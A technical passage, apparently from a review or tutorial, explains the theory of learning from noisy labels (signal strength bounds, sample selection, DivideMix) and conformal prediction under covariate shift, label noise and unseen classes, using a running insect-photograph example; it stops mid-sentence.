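Suppose a classifier can distinguish only sharp photographs from blurred ones. Sharp photographs make up 90% of the total and always show midges, which technicians label correctly. The other 10% are blurred, and technicians label half of them as mayflies and half as midges. The blurred specimens could all be mayflies, half of them mislabelled as midges, or all be midges, half of them mislabelled as mayflies. Both explanations predict the same recorded labels, however many specimens the laboratory collects.

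If the classifier calls blurred specimens mayflies, its error is 0% under the first explanation and 10% under the second, and the reverse if it calls them midges. Whatever the learner does, its expected errors under the two explanations add up to 10%, so at least one of them is 5% or more. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires the two flip rates to add up to less than 100% at every input, so that the recorded label remains informative about the true one. Both explanations meet this condition, so it doesn't rule out either of them.

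Errors that depend on the input can also be harmless. If technicians mislabel both classes at the same rate on any one photograph, and that rate is always below 50%, the argument about symmetric noise applies to each photograph separately, so the best classifier doesn't change. Im and Grigas credit this result to Menon and colleagues (2018). Errors are harmful when they mostly go in one direction on some inputs.

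### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much the recorded labels reveal about the best prediction at each input. With p_k(x) and p̃_k(x) again the probabilities that class k is the true and the recorded label, the relative signal strength is

$$M(x)=\min_j\frac{\max_i\tilde p_i(x)-\tilde p_j(x)}{\max_i p_i(x)-p_j(x)}$$

with 0/0 counted as infinity. Suppose a photograph certainly shows a mayfly, and technicians record it as a mayfly with probability 60%, a midge with 30% and a stonefly with 10%. The ratio is (0.6 − 0.3)/1 = 0.3 for the midge and 0.5 for the stonefly, so the signal strength is 0.3. If "midge" were the most common recorded label, the signal strength would be zero. It is also zero for the blurred photographs above, where the two labels are equally common.

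The theory considers all problems in which the signal strength exceeds some κ on all but a share ε of the inputs. Let R* be the lowest error that any classifier can achieve on the true labels, and c a constant. For every learning algorithm that receives n noisy examples, some problem of this kind leads to an expected excess error of at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat h)\big]-R^*\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\varepsilon+\frac{c}{\kappa\sqrt n}$$

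The first term never shrinks. To prove it, Zhu and colleagues consider an input that occurs with probability ε and always gets the same recorded label, though its true class could be any of the K classes. The data are identical in all K cases, so even the best guess is wrong in a fraction 1 − 1/K of them. With 10 classes and 5% of inputs in the weak region, the irreducible loss is 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%. With two classes, the loss is ε/2, which gives the 5% in the blurred photograph example.

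The second term shrinks as the laboratory collects more labels, but more slowly when the signal is weak. At κ = 0.3 it is 3.3 times as large as at κ = 1, so the laboratory needs about 11 times as many labels to reduce it to the same size.

This bound describes the worst case, which not every dataset with a weak region will reach. At some weak inputs, the correct label is still recorded slightly more often than any other, so it can be identified with enough data. Zhu and colleagues show that, under a further condition on how quickly such inputs become rare, only inputs where the most common recorded label is wrong add to the irreducible part of their upper bound.

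### Why ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

That upper bound applies to the simplest possible method, which is to minimize mistakes on the recorded labels as if they were correct. At an input where the signal strength exceeds κ, choosing class j instead of the best class costs p_max − p_j on the true labels. By the definition of signal strength, this is at most 1/κ times the cost on the recorded labels. At a weak input the cost is at most 1. Averaging over all inputs gives, for any classifier h,

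$$R(h)-R^*\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac1\kappa\big(\tilde R(h)-\tilde R^*\big)$$

where R̃ is the error measured against recorded labels and R̃* is its lowest possible value. If the hypothesis space contains the best classifier for the recorded labels, minimizing mistakes on them makes the bracket shrink roughly as √(V/n), where V is a multi-class version of the VC dimension. With 10 classes and a weak region of 5%, the irreducible loss is therefore at most 5%, compared with the 4.5% that no method can avoid in the worst case. The difference arises because the lower bound allows the learner to know where the weak region is and to guess at random there.

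"Nearly optimal" refers to learners that know nothing else about the errors. With the earlier flip rates of 20% for mayflies and 10% for midges, a photograph with a 55% chance of showing a mayfly has zero signal strength. A learner that ignores the noise gets such photographs wrong however much data it has, but one that knows the flip rates can correct its threshold. The bound is also of little use for a large network trained from scratch, because V is too large compared with n.

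### What other guarantees assume

Im and Grigas limit how severe the noise is at each input, rather than how many inputs have severe noise. For two classes whose flip rates add up to at most ρ at every input, minimizing mistakes on noisy labels gives an excess error of at most 3ρ plus a sampling term. No method can guarantee less than ρ/16, even if some inputs are anchor points, whose class is certain. Both bounds are proportional to ρ but far apart. At ρ = 20%, they are 60% and 1.25%. In the example with blurred photographs, ρ is 50%, so the upper bound is 150%, which is useless, whereas the bound based on signal strength gives 10%.

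Stronger assumptions can remove the irreducible loss. Zhu and colleagues prove that if each photograph leaves no doubt about its class, label noise leaves the best classifier unchanged if and only if every photograph's true class is its most likely recorded label. With ten classes, this condition can hold even when nearly 90% of the labels are wrong. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) proves that certain robust losses tolerate input-dependent noise if the best model has zero loss on clean data and the flip rates stay within limits. For two classes, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that if a perfect classifier exists, learning from labels with malicious errors is statistically no harder than learning from labels with random ones. None of the three results applies if some photographs are ambiguous even to an expert.

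*Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) instead uses upper limits on the flip rates to separate inputs whose best label is certain from the rest. If technicians never mislabel either class more than 30% of the time, a photograph that is more likely to show a midge will be recorded as "mayfly" with probability at most (1 + 0.3)/2 = 65%. Any photograph whose probability of being recorded as "mayfly" is above 65% is therefore best labelled "mayfly", and by the same argument any photograph below 35% is best labelled "midge". An expert then checks a random sample of those in between, and training gives these few examples extra weight.

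In tests on a small image dataset with flip rates of up to 50%, a linear classifier reached 68.7% accuracy when trained on the noisy labels, 64.5% on the safe examples alone and 75.6% on the safe examples plus 20 checked ones. Adding the same 20 checked labels to the noisy data gave 69.2%. The method needs accurate estimates of the noisy-label probabilities, and the laboratory has to know the limits on the flip rates or estimate them from similar photographs.

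### Selecting labels that look correct

Most specialised methods for deep networks look for wrong labels during training. They rely on the fact that mislabelled examples tend to be harder for a network to learn than correctly labelled ones, which Zhu, Dong and Liu (2022) call the memorization effect in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*. Early in training, a network improves fastest by learning patterns that many examples share. Correct mayfly labels all support the same pattern, but the network can fit scattered wrong labels only by memorizing individual photographs, which takes longer.

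**Small-loss selection** uses this delay:

1. Train the network on all the data for a few passes.
2. Compute the loss of each example against its recorded label.
3. If about 20% of the labels are wrong, set aside the 20% of examples with the highest loss.
4. Train on the rest, and repeat from step 2.

Selecting training examples by their low loss assumes that wrong labels have higher losses than correct ones and that the developer knows roughly how many are wrong. Input-dependent errors can violate the first assumption. If technicians record most blurred mayflies as midges, the network learns that pattern early. Suppose it gives such a photograph a 90% probability of showing a midge and a 10% probability of showing a mayfly. The wrong label "midge" then has a cross-entropy loss of 0.11 and the correct label "mayfly" a loss of 2.30, so the procedure keeps the wrong labels and discards the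 correct ones. Zhu, Dong and Liu also warn that a network may find rare correct examples harder to learn than common mislabelled ones. Selection could therefore remove a rare species from the training data.

**Co-teaching** (Han et al., 2018) trains two networks from different random starting weights. In each small batch, each network picks the examples on which its loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. The share of examples they keep starts at 100% and falls to the estimated share of correct labels. A single network that selects its own data tends to reinforce its early mistakes. Two networks may make different early mistakes, but both learn the technicians' shared mistake about blurred mayflies.

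**DivideMix**, which Li, Socher and Hoi published in 2020, keeps the suspicious photographs but discards their labels:

1. Train two networks briefly on all the data.
2. Fit two bell curves to one network's losses. The probability that an example belongs to the low-loss curve serves as the probability that its label is correct.
3. For the other network, treat the examples above a chosen probability as labelled and the rest as unlabelled.
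4. Blend the recorded labels in the first group with the network's own predictions, and give the second group labels that average both networks' predictions.
5. Train on mixtures of pairs of photographs and their labels, then repeat from step 2 with the networks' roles exchanged.

DivideMix assumes that the losses form two separate groups and that the networks' predictions for the suspicious photographs are mostly right.

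Zhu, Dong and Liu compare each recorded label with those of the most similar photographs. They find these photographs using features from a pretrained model, so they don't train on the noisy labels. Their method requires similar photographs to have the same true class and the same flip rates. It fails on blurred mayflies because their neighbours are also blurred and mostly carry the wrong label.

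Yang and colleagues note that heuristic methods such as sample selection are not guaranteed to converge to the best classifier for clean data. Refining these methods can't provide that guarantee without a further assumption, because they use only the recorded labels, which are identical under the two explanations of the blurred photographs. If we assume, as is natural, that the most common recorded label is right for nearly every input, then ignoring the noise would also work with enough data. Selection would mainly help by keeping the classifier from memorizing errors in a limited dataset.

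### Results with human errors

Fixed features also prevent much of this memorization. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the noisy labels, using features from pretrained networks that they left unchanged. The table compares their results with those published for DivideMix and ProMix, another selection method. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain CIFAR images with labels from human annotators. The "Worst" version of CIFAR-10N uses a wrong label whenever any of three annotators gave one, so 40.2% of its labels are wrong. All these results date from 2024 or earlier.

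| Method | CIFAR-10N, one annotator (%) | CIFAR-10N, Worst (%) | CIFAR-100N (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DivideMix | 95.2 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| ProMix | 97.4 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| Linear, ResNet-50 features from ImageNet | 88.6 | 85.3 | 62.9 |
| Linear, ResNet-50 features from unlabelled CIFAR images | 91.7 | 87.8 | 58.0 |
| Linear, DINOv2 features | 98.8 | 95.7 | 83.2 |

DINOv2 is a large image model trained without labels. The linear classifier beat the specialised methods only with these features, so its lead is due to the quality of DINOv2 at least as much as to the theory. Noise still lowered accuracy, since clean labels gave 99.3% on CIFAR-10 and 92.9% on CIFAR-100. A robust loss on the same features raised accuracy with the Worst labels to 96.7%, slightly above ProMix, but no specialised loss helped on CIFAR-100N.

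Zhu and colleagues compared linear classifiers trained on clean and on noisy labels, and estimated that the signal is zero on at most 4% of inputs in the Worst version. This would explain why accuracy stayed high even though 40% of the labels were wrong. In tests with artificial errors and DINOv2 features, accuracy was 99.1% when half the labels were wrong at random, but 74.7% when half were wrong in a way that depended on the image.

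The features must stay fixed. With a smaller version of DINOv2, fine-tuning the whole network after fitting the linear classifier raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% with clean labels but lowered it from 91.1% to 67.4% with the Worst labels.

More recent work qualifies the case for ignoring the noise. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) trained classifiers on the intermediate features of a pretrained network and tested them under domain shift. Accuracy was 83.2% when the classifiers were trained directly on the noisy labels and 85.2% when the data were first split into labelled and unlabelled parts for semi-supervised training. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) studies linear classifiers with only 5,000 labels, a tenth as many as in the CIFAR training sets, where, according to the paper, noise should matter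 most. With 512 features and ten classes, such a classifier has 5,120 weights, more than the number of labels, so it too can memorize errors.

For developers whose images look unlike those used to train public models, *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) proposes pretraining a network on their own images without labels, then fine-tuning it on the noisy labels.

### Labels from language models

Developers increasingly use language models to label data. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) describes these errors as largely unexplored and more dependent on context than the noise in earlier studies. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to generate realistic errors in datasets such as a catalogue of history books, leaving between 24.6% and 57.5% of the labels wrong. Because the purpose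 was to produce noise, these rates do not measure how often a language model errs when a developer wants accurate labels.

A model's labels can do more damage than careless human labels, even when far fewer of them are wrong, because the model repeats its mistakes. Suppose a model always gives the same photograph the same label and is wrong about 10% of photographs. The flip rate at each input is then either 0% or 100%, so the region without signal is the full 10%, and with ten classes the irreducible loss in the worst case is 9%. In CIFAR-10N's Worst version, four times as many labels are wrong, but the estimated region is less than half as large. A classifier trained on the model's labels can still average out mistakes that are scattered among similar photographs, but it will learn a consistent confusion between two species. Relabelling with the same model does not reveal the confusion,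 and other models may share it.

### Specialised methods or a few checked labels

A laboratory with noisy labels can start with strong pretrained features and a linear classifier. This approach takes little compute, has few settings to tune and has a guarantee with explicit assumptions. Specialised training is more attractive when the available features separate the species poorly, as the two ResNet-50 rows in the table suggest, or when labels are few. Choosing between them requires testing both, and noisy labels are a poor basis for the test because a classifier can score better on them by reproducing the technicians' mistakes.

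Checked labels provide information that neither approach can extract from the recorded labels. In the example with blurred photographs, an expert can settle which explanation is correct by examining one blurred specimen under a microscope. If the blurred specimens were instead a mixture with 60% mayflies, checking about 70 of them would identify the majority class correctly 95% of the time. The laboratory should therefore check some specimens at random, to measure the overall error, and additional ones where technicians disagree or photographs are poor. Checking only where technicians disagree could miss mistakes they share.

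## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, turns the outputs of any trained classifier into prediction sets, which are sets of classes that contain the true class with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The guarantee does not depend on how good the classifier is, but it requires a calibration set that has correct labels and resembles the deployment data.

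### Split conformal prediction

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. The method starts from a score s(x, y) that measures how badly class y fits photograph x. A simple choice is one minus the softmax probability of y. Higher scores mean a worse fit, the reverse of the detector scores for unseen classes.

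1. Train the classifier, and hold out n labelled specimens for calibration.
2. Compute the score Sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) of each calibration specimen's true class.
3. Sort these scores. The threshold q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new photograph x, list every class y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With 999 calibration specimens and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the list contains every species with a softmax probability of at least 15%. A photograph with probabilities of 60% for mayfly, 25% for stonefly, 10% for midge and 5% for caddisfly gets the list "mayfly, stonefly".

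The list contains the true class exactly when the new specimen's score for that class is at most q. Without ties, this means that the score ranks 900th or lower among all 1,000 scores, counting from the smallest. If the specimens are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)=P\big(\text{rank}\le\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\big)=\frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha$$

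Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, and ties can only increase it. With fewer than nine calibration specimens at α = 0.1, step 3 requires a score beyond the largest one, so the list has to include every class.

### Coverage is an average, and long lists can achieve it

The 90% is an average over all inputs. Suppose that 90% of specimens come from lakes and 10% from streams. Lists that contain the true species for 93% of lake specimens and 63% of stream specimens have exactly 90% coverage.

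The laboratory can guarantee 90% coverage (α = 0.1) for each species separately, which is called label-conditional coverage, by computing each species' threshold from its own calibration specimens. Any species with fewer than nine calibration specimens then appears on every list.

Coverage also does not measure whether the lists are useful. A procedure can achieve 90% coverage by ignoring the photograph, listing all 40 species nine times out of ten and listing none otherwise. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the theorem still holds when the scores are random noise. Each list is then a random selection of species, with 36 of the 40 on average. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

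The simple softmax score tends to give the shortest lists on average, but it covers difficult groups too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) instead score a class y by adding its softmax probability to those of all more probable classes. In the example photograph, the APS score of "stonefly" is 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. The resulting lists are longer when the classifier spreads its probability over many species.

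### Reweighting for covariate and label shift

If lakes and streams each supply half of the deployment specimens, the threshold from the example covers only (93% + 63%)/2 = 78%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the 90% by giving each calibration score the importance weight w(Xᵢ), the ratio of the target density to the source density. The threshold now depends on the new photograph x:

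$$q(x)=\min\left\{t:\ \frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i\le t}w(X_i)}{w(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(X_i)}\ge 1-\alpha\right\}$$

This works because, if the calibration specimens and the new one are mixed together under covariate shift, the probability that a given specimen is the one from deployment is proportional to its weight. Equal weights produce the uniform rank used in the original proof. In the example, the weighted threshold is higher and might cover 98% of lake specimens and 82% of stream specimens, which averages 90% in the new mix.

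The total weight used to set the threshold includes the new specimen's own weight. The 999 calibration weights add up to about 999, so a new photograph with a weight above 111 makes up more than a tenth of the total. No threshold then reaches 90%, so the list includes every species. The theorem also requires that every kind of deployment input could occur in the calibration data, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states.

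According to *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024), even correct weights reduce the effective sample size, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to the next. How much this affects a PAC guarantee, which has to hold for nearly every calibration set, depends on the analysis. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the weight is about 21 for some inputs and 0.99 for the rest. With a bound that scales with the largest weight, the calibration set counts as if it were about 21 times smaller. But the weights must average 1, so the inputs with the large weight must be very rare, and by the usual formula the effective sample size falls by less than a quarter.

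The original theory assumes known weights, as does *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024). With estimated weights, the 90% guarantee applies to a deployment distribution that matches the estimates. Suppose the laboratory believes that streams supply 30% of the new specimens when they supply 50%. It might choose a threshold that covers 96% of lake specimens and 76% of stream specimens. That gives 90% coverage in the assumed mix but 86% in the real one.

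Podkopaev and Ramdas extended reweighting to label shift in 2021, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. Each class's weight is its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in calibration. Since the new specimen's class is unknown, the procedure tests each candidate class y with its own threshold, using the weight of y in place of w(x). Black-box shift estimation can provide these weights.

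Setting a separate threshold for each species removes the need for weights. Label shift doesn't change the distribution of photographs within each species, so if every species has at least 90% coverage, any mix of them does too. Using separate thresholds makes the lists longer, especially where rare species have few calibration specimens.

### When the form of the shift is unknown

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event:

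$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

Let P be the distribution of calibration pairs (photograph and true class) and Q that of deployment pairs. For a fixed calibration set, "the list contains the true class" is an event, so its probability changes by at most TV(P, Q) between the two. Averaging over calibration sets gives

$$P_Q\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

This bound holds for any kind of shift, but it can be far below the actual coverage. When the share of stream specimens rises from 10% to 50%, the distance is 40 percentage points and the bound guarantees only 50% coverage, while the actual coverage is 78%. If a new lamp makes every photograph slightly brighter than any in the calibration set, the distance is 100 points and the bound guarantees nothing, even if brightness doesn't affect the classifier's output.

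Comparing only the scores of the true classes gives a tighter bound. Barber and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and note that features irrelevant to the prediction then matter much less. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative score curves. This distance is often much smaller than total variation, and it is enough to bound the loss of coverage because coverage depends only on how many scores fall below the threshold.

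Measuring either distance on the scores requires deployment labels, and a laboratory with enough of those could recalibrate instead. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, avoid this requirement for classifiers. The true class of an unlabelled photograph is unknown, but its score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all classes. These extremes bound the deployment score curve and therefore the loss of coverage, averaged over all values of α. The bound can be loose, so Correia and Louizos mainly use it as a training objective, choosing calibration weights that minimise it.

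For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues give recent specimens more weight. If the specimens are independent and Pᵢ is the distribution of the i-th one, fixed weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 limit the loss of coverage to

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\cdot 2\,\mathrm{TV}(P_i,P_{n+1})}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i}$$

Suppose the distance to the present grows by 0.1 percentage points with each specimen further back. With 999 equally weighted specimens, the bound on coverage loss from this formula is almost 100 points. If each specimen instead has 0.95 times the weight of the next more recent one, the bound is less than four points. A smaller factor would reduce the bound further, but with a factor below 0.9 the new specimen holds more than a tenth of the total weight, and every list includes all species.

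These weights don't require a density ratio, and coverage stays at the full 90% if the data are exchangeable. However, the laboratory has to fix the weights without looking at the data, and the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurately it assumes the speed of the drift. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while that of the weighted intervals stayed close to it.

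### Adaptive conformal inference

If the true label arrives after each prediction, the threshold can follow the shift. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, does this with one line of arithmetic. Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, write the update for scores between 0 and 1 in the following form, with γ as the step size:

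$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+\gamma\,\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{list } t \text{ missed the true class}]-\alpha\big)$$

With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, each miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success lowers it by 0.005. The threshold is stable only if there is one miss for every nine successes. Adding up the updates over T specimens gives

$$\frac{\text{number of misses}}{T}-\alpha=\frac{\tau_{T+1}-\tau_1}{\gamma T}$$

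The threshold stays bounded. When it is above 1, the list includes every class, so there are no misses and the threshold falls. When it is below 0, the list is empty and the threshold rises. If the threshold starts between 0 and 1, the difference on the right is at most (1 + γ)/(γT), or 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 specimens. This bound requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds under any shift, including concept shift.

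The guarantee covers average performance over time, not any particular specimen. After a sudden change, the lists may omit the correct class for many specimens in a row before the threshold adjusts, and the method can compensate with needlessly long lists later. It also needs a label for every specimen, so it suits a laboratory only if a taxonomist eventually identifies them all. If the taxonomist makes mistakes, the method controls how often the lists contain the recorded class, not the true one.

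### Wrong labels in the calibration set

Ordinary split conformal prediction has the same problem when calibration labels are wrong. Suppose 50 of the 999 labels are wrong at random, and the classifier assigns them such low probabilities that they get the 50 highest scores. The 900th smallest score is then the 900th smallest among the 949 correct labels, and coverage rises to 900/950, or 94.7%.

In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated prediction sets on CIFAR-10H, where about 50 people labelled each image. They used one person's label for each image, and about 5% of these labels differed from the majority vote. The sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, above the 90% target. In a simulation with ten classes and 5% wrong labels, random label flips raised coverage to about 94%, and flips between easily confused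 classes also raised it. Coverage fell when annotators recorded the rarest class as the most common one.

Einbinder and colleagues also prove that for any label noise, some score function gives lower coverage than it would with clean labels. They regard such cases as unusual and conclude that users should feel safe calibrating with noisy labels. A cautious user can still fall back on the total variation bound. If at most 5% of labels are wrong, the distance is at most five points, so calibrating for 95% guarantees 90%. (The corollary in the paper prints this adjustment to α with the opposite sign, which would shorten the lists instead.)

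Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, calculate the effect for any kind of noise, for lists with a separate threshold q_k per class. Let F_k(t) be the share of true members of class k whose score for that class is at most t, and F̃_k(t) the same share among specimens recorded as class k. If n_k calibration specimens are recorded as class k and no scores are tied, then

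$$1-\alpha+\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k]\;\le\;P\big(k\in C(X)\mid Y=k\big)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k]+\frac{1}{n_k+1},\qquad \Delta_k=F_k(q_k)-\tilde F_k(q_k)$$

Δ_k can be positive or negative. If some midges are recorded as mayflies, they fit the mayfly class badly, which raises its threshold and its coverage. But suppose 20% of mayflies are blurred and technicians record all of these as midges. Only sharp mayflies then set the mayfly threshold. It covers 90% of sharp mayflies but may miss every blurred one, so coverage for all mayflies could fall to 72%.

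The two papers disagree more about what to recommend than about the facts. Sesia and colleagues also found that ordinary calibration gave overly long lists on CIFAR-10H, but they object that the extra length is a real drawback and that nothing rules out lists that are too short.

Two papers from 2025 settle the direction for uniform noise, in which a label drawn at random from all K classes replaces the recorded one with probability ε. A list contains such a random label with probability equal to its length divided by K. Calibration fixes the coverage of recorded labels at 1 − α, so with a large calibration set

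$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot\text{true coverage}+\varepsilon\cdot\frac{\text{average length}}{K}=1-\alpha$$

True coverage therefore exceeds 1 − α exactly when the average length is below K(1 − α). With 40 species and a 90% target, the lists must average fewer than 36 species, which any useful classifier achieves. Xi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for adaptive conformal inference. Einbinder and colleagues are therefore right to be optimistic about uniform noise, but errors that depend on the class or the photograph can still reduce coverage.

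### Correcting the threshold, and the limit with many classes

Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, solve the same equation for the true coverage. For each candidate threshold, their method measures how often the lists contain the recorded label and how long they are, and then calculates

$$\text{estimated true coverage}=\frac{\text{coverage of recorded labels}-\varepsilon\cdot\text{average length}/K}{1-\varepsilon}$$

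It picks a threshold at which this estimate is at least 1 − α plus a margin for sampling error. With probability 1 − δ over the calibration set, the true coverage is then at least 1 − α. The margin is

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For n = 10,000, ε = 20% and δ = 0.1%, the margin is three points, however many classes there are. The margins in earlier corrections by Sesia and colleagues and by Clarkson and colleagues grow with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, the margin of Sesia and colleagues is 16 points, which raises their method's coverage target to 106% and forces it to list every class.

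The table gives average list length, with coverage in brackets, for the simple softmax score at ε = 20% and a 90% target.

| Calibration | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean labels | 0.9 (90.0%) | 2.0 (90.0%) | 3.6 (90.0%) |
| Noisy labels, uncorrected | 5.1 (99.8%) | 50.1 (99.9%) | 501.3 (100.0%) |
| Sesia and colleagues | 1.1 (96.0%) | 100.0 (100.0%) | 1,000.0 (100.0%) |
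| Clarkson and colleagues | 1.1 (95.7%) | 11.1 (98.7%) | 1,000.0 (100.0%) |
| Penso and colleagues | 1.1 (95.9%) | 2.5 (93.0%) | 4.8 (91.9%) |
| Corrected, no margin | 0.9 (90.0%) | 2.0 (89.9%) | 3.6 (90.0%) |

The second row shows how harmful "conservative" coverage can be. Lists that always contain the true class cover only about 80% of the recorded labels, so they must include about half of all classes to reach 90%. The last row shows that the correction itself works and that even the smallest margin is pessimistic.

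The constant margin applies only to uniform noise at a known rate. For a general noise matrix, Penso and colleagues give a corrected threshold, but they acknowledge that no existing margin is effective with many classes. An insect laboratory whose technicians confuse particular pairs of species faces this problem. Assuming the wrong noise rate also changes coverage. Suppose the laboratory wants 90% true coverage and assumes ε = 15% when the rate is 10%. If its lists are short compared with the number of species, it aims for 0.85 × 90% = 76.5% coverage of recorded labels, which gives true coverage of 76.5%/0.9 = 85%.

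Xi and colleagues apply the same subtraction to each update of adaptive conformal inference. On ImageNet with 15% noise, this reduced the average prediction set from 171 classes to 13 and the gap between actual coverage and the 90% target from 8.4 percentage points to 0.2.

### Lists that can include a new class

No list of known species contains a species that the laboratory has never recorded. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, measure the cost. If the n labelled specimens and the new one are exchangeable, and p_new is the probability that the new one belongs to a class not among the n, the coverage of ordinary conformal lists satisfies

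$$1-\alpha-p_{\text{new}}\;\le\;\text{coverage}\;\le\;1-p_{\text{new}}$$

One example uses the Dirichlet process, a standard model of sampling from an unlimited number of classes. After n specimens, the next one belongs to a new class with probability θ/(θ + n), where θ controls how diverse the population is. With θ = 100 and n = 100, this probability is 50%, so coverage cannot exceed 50% despite a nominal level of 90%.

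Xie and colleagues therefore allow the list to contain a placeholder, the "joker", which stands for any class not yet recorded. Adding the joker to every list would restore coverage but tell the user nothing, so the method drops it when a test rejects the hypothesis that the specimen's class is new. The simplest test uses only M₁, the number of classes that occur exactly once among the n labels:

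$$\psi=\frac{M_1+1}{n+1}$$

If the new specimen belongs to a new species, that species occurs exactly once among all n + 1 specimens, which makes the specimen a singleton. As in the rank argument, exchangeability makes each specimen equally likely to be the last one, so the chance that the last one is a singleton is the number of singletons divided by n + 1. The number of singletons is M₁ + 1 if the last specimen is new. Dropping the joker whenever ψ ≤ 2% therefore misses a new species on at most 2% of all specimens. The formula is almost the same as M₁/n, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of finding a new species, which Good published in 1953.

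With 1,999 labelled specimens and 39 species recorded once, ψ is 40/2,000 = 2% for every new photograph. A refined test also uses the photograph itself. It scores how closely each specimen resembles the species recorded at least twice, and counts a species recorded once only if its specimen scores at least as high as the new one. If nine of the 39 do, ψ falls to 10/2,000 = 0.5%. This makes the joker easier to drop from the prediction set when a new specimen looks very familiar.

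The complete method divides α between three errors: omitting a known class from the list, omitting the joker for a new class, and returning only the joker for a known class. The three error probabilities add up to at most α, which proves the coverage guarantee but can make the lists longer than necessary. Xie and colleagues choose the division by cross-validation. The proof requires a fixed division, so it no longer formally applies, though coverage was still maintained in their experiments.

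The method also assigns rare classes mainly to the training set, so that the classifier can learn from them, and reweights the calibration scores to compensate for the uneven split. In simulations with 2,000 specimens and θ between 0 and 1,000, ordinary lists fell further below their 90% target as new classes became more common. At θ = 1,000, a third of specimens belong to new classes, so ordinary lists cannot exceed 67% coverage. Lists with the joker kept their coverage, and the uneven split made them substantially shorter.

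The results were similar on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs from which Xie and colleagues sampled 2,000 people. With 2,000 to 6,000 labelled images, the joker method always reached its 80% target. Ordinary lists fell short of that target when there were few labelled images and many test photographs showed someone new.

### New labels that are not outliers

Whereas the outlier p-values of Bates and colleagues limit false alarms, the Good–Turing test limits how often the method misses a new class, because its null hypothesis is that the class is new. It needs no examples of new classes because Xie and colleagues assume that all specimens, old and new, are exchangeable draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, a new species is a rare one that happened not to turn up earlier, and the number of species recorded once indicates how many are still to come.

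The limit applies to all specimens together, not to the new ones alone. If 1% of specimens belong to new species, a method with a 2% allowance may leave out the joker for all of that 1%.

An invasive mosquito that reaches the lake after calibration breaks the assumption, because no earlier sample could have contained it. Suppose the laboratory's 1,999 labelled specimens include no species recorded only once. Then ψ is 0.05% for every photograph, and the joker never appears. If the mosquito makes up 10% of the next catch, lists with 90% coverage on the known species cover only 81% of all specimens, because they never include the new species. This still satisfies the total variation bound, which guarantees 80% coverage when the distance is 10 points.

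## When unseen classes, shift and noisy labels occur together

In the mosquito example, the known species looked the same as before and every calibration label was correct. A real laboratory may face a new species, a new lamp and careless labelling in the same season. It then cannot rely on guarantees that each cover only one of these problems, and one problem can undermine the remedy for another.

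Suppose the laboratory calibrates its lists for 90% coverage. In deployment, the known classes differ from the calibration data by a total variation distance of three percentage points, and 5% of specimens belong to new species. By the total variation bound, the lists still cover at least 87% of known specimens. Without a placeholder for new classes, they cover none of the new ones, so

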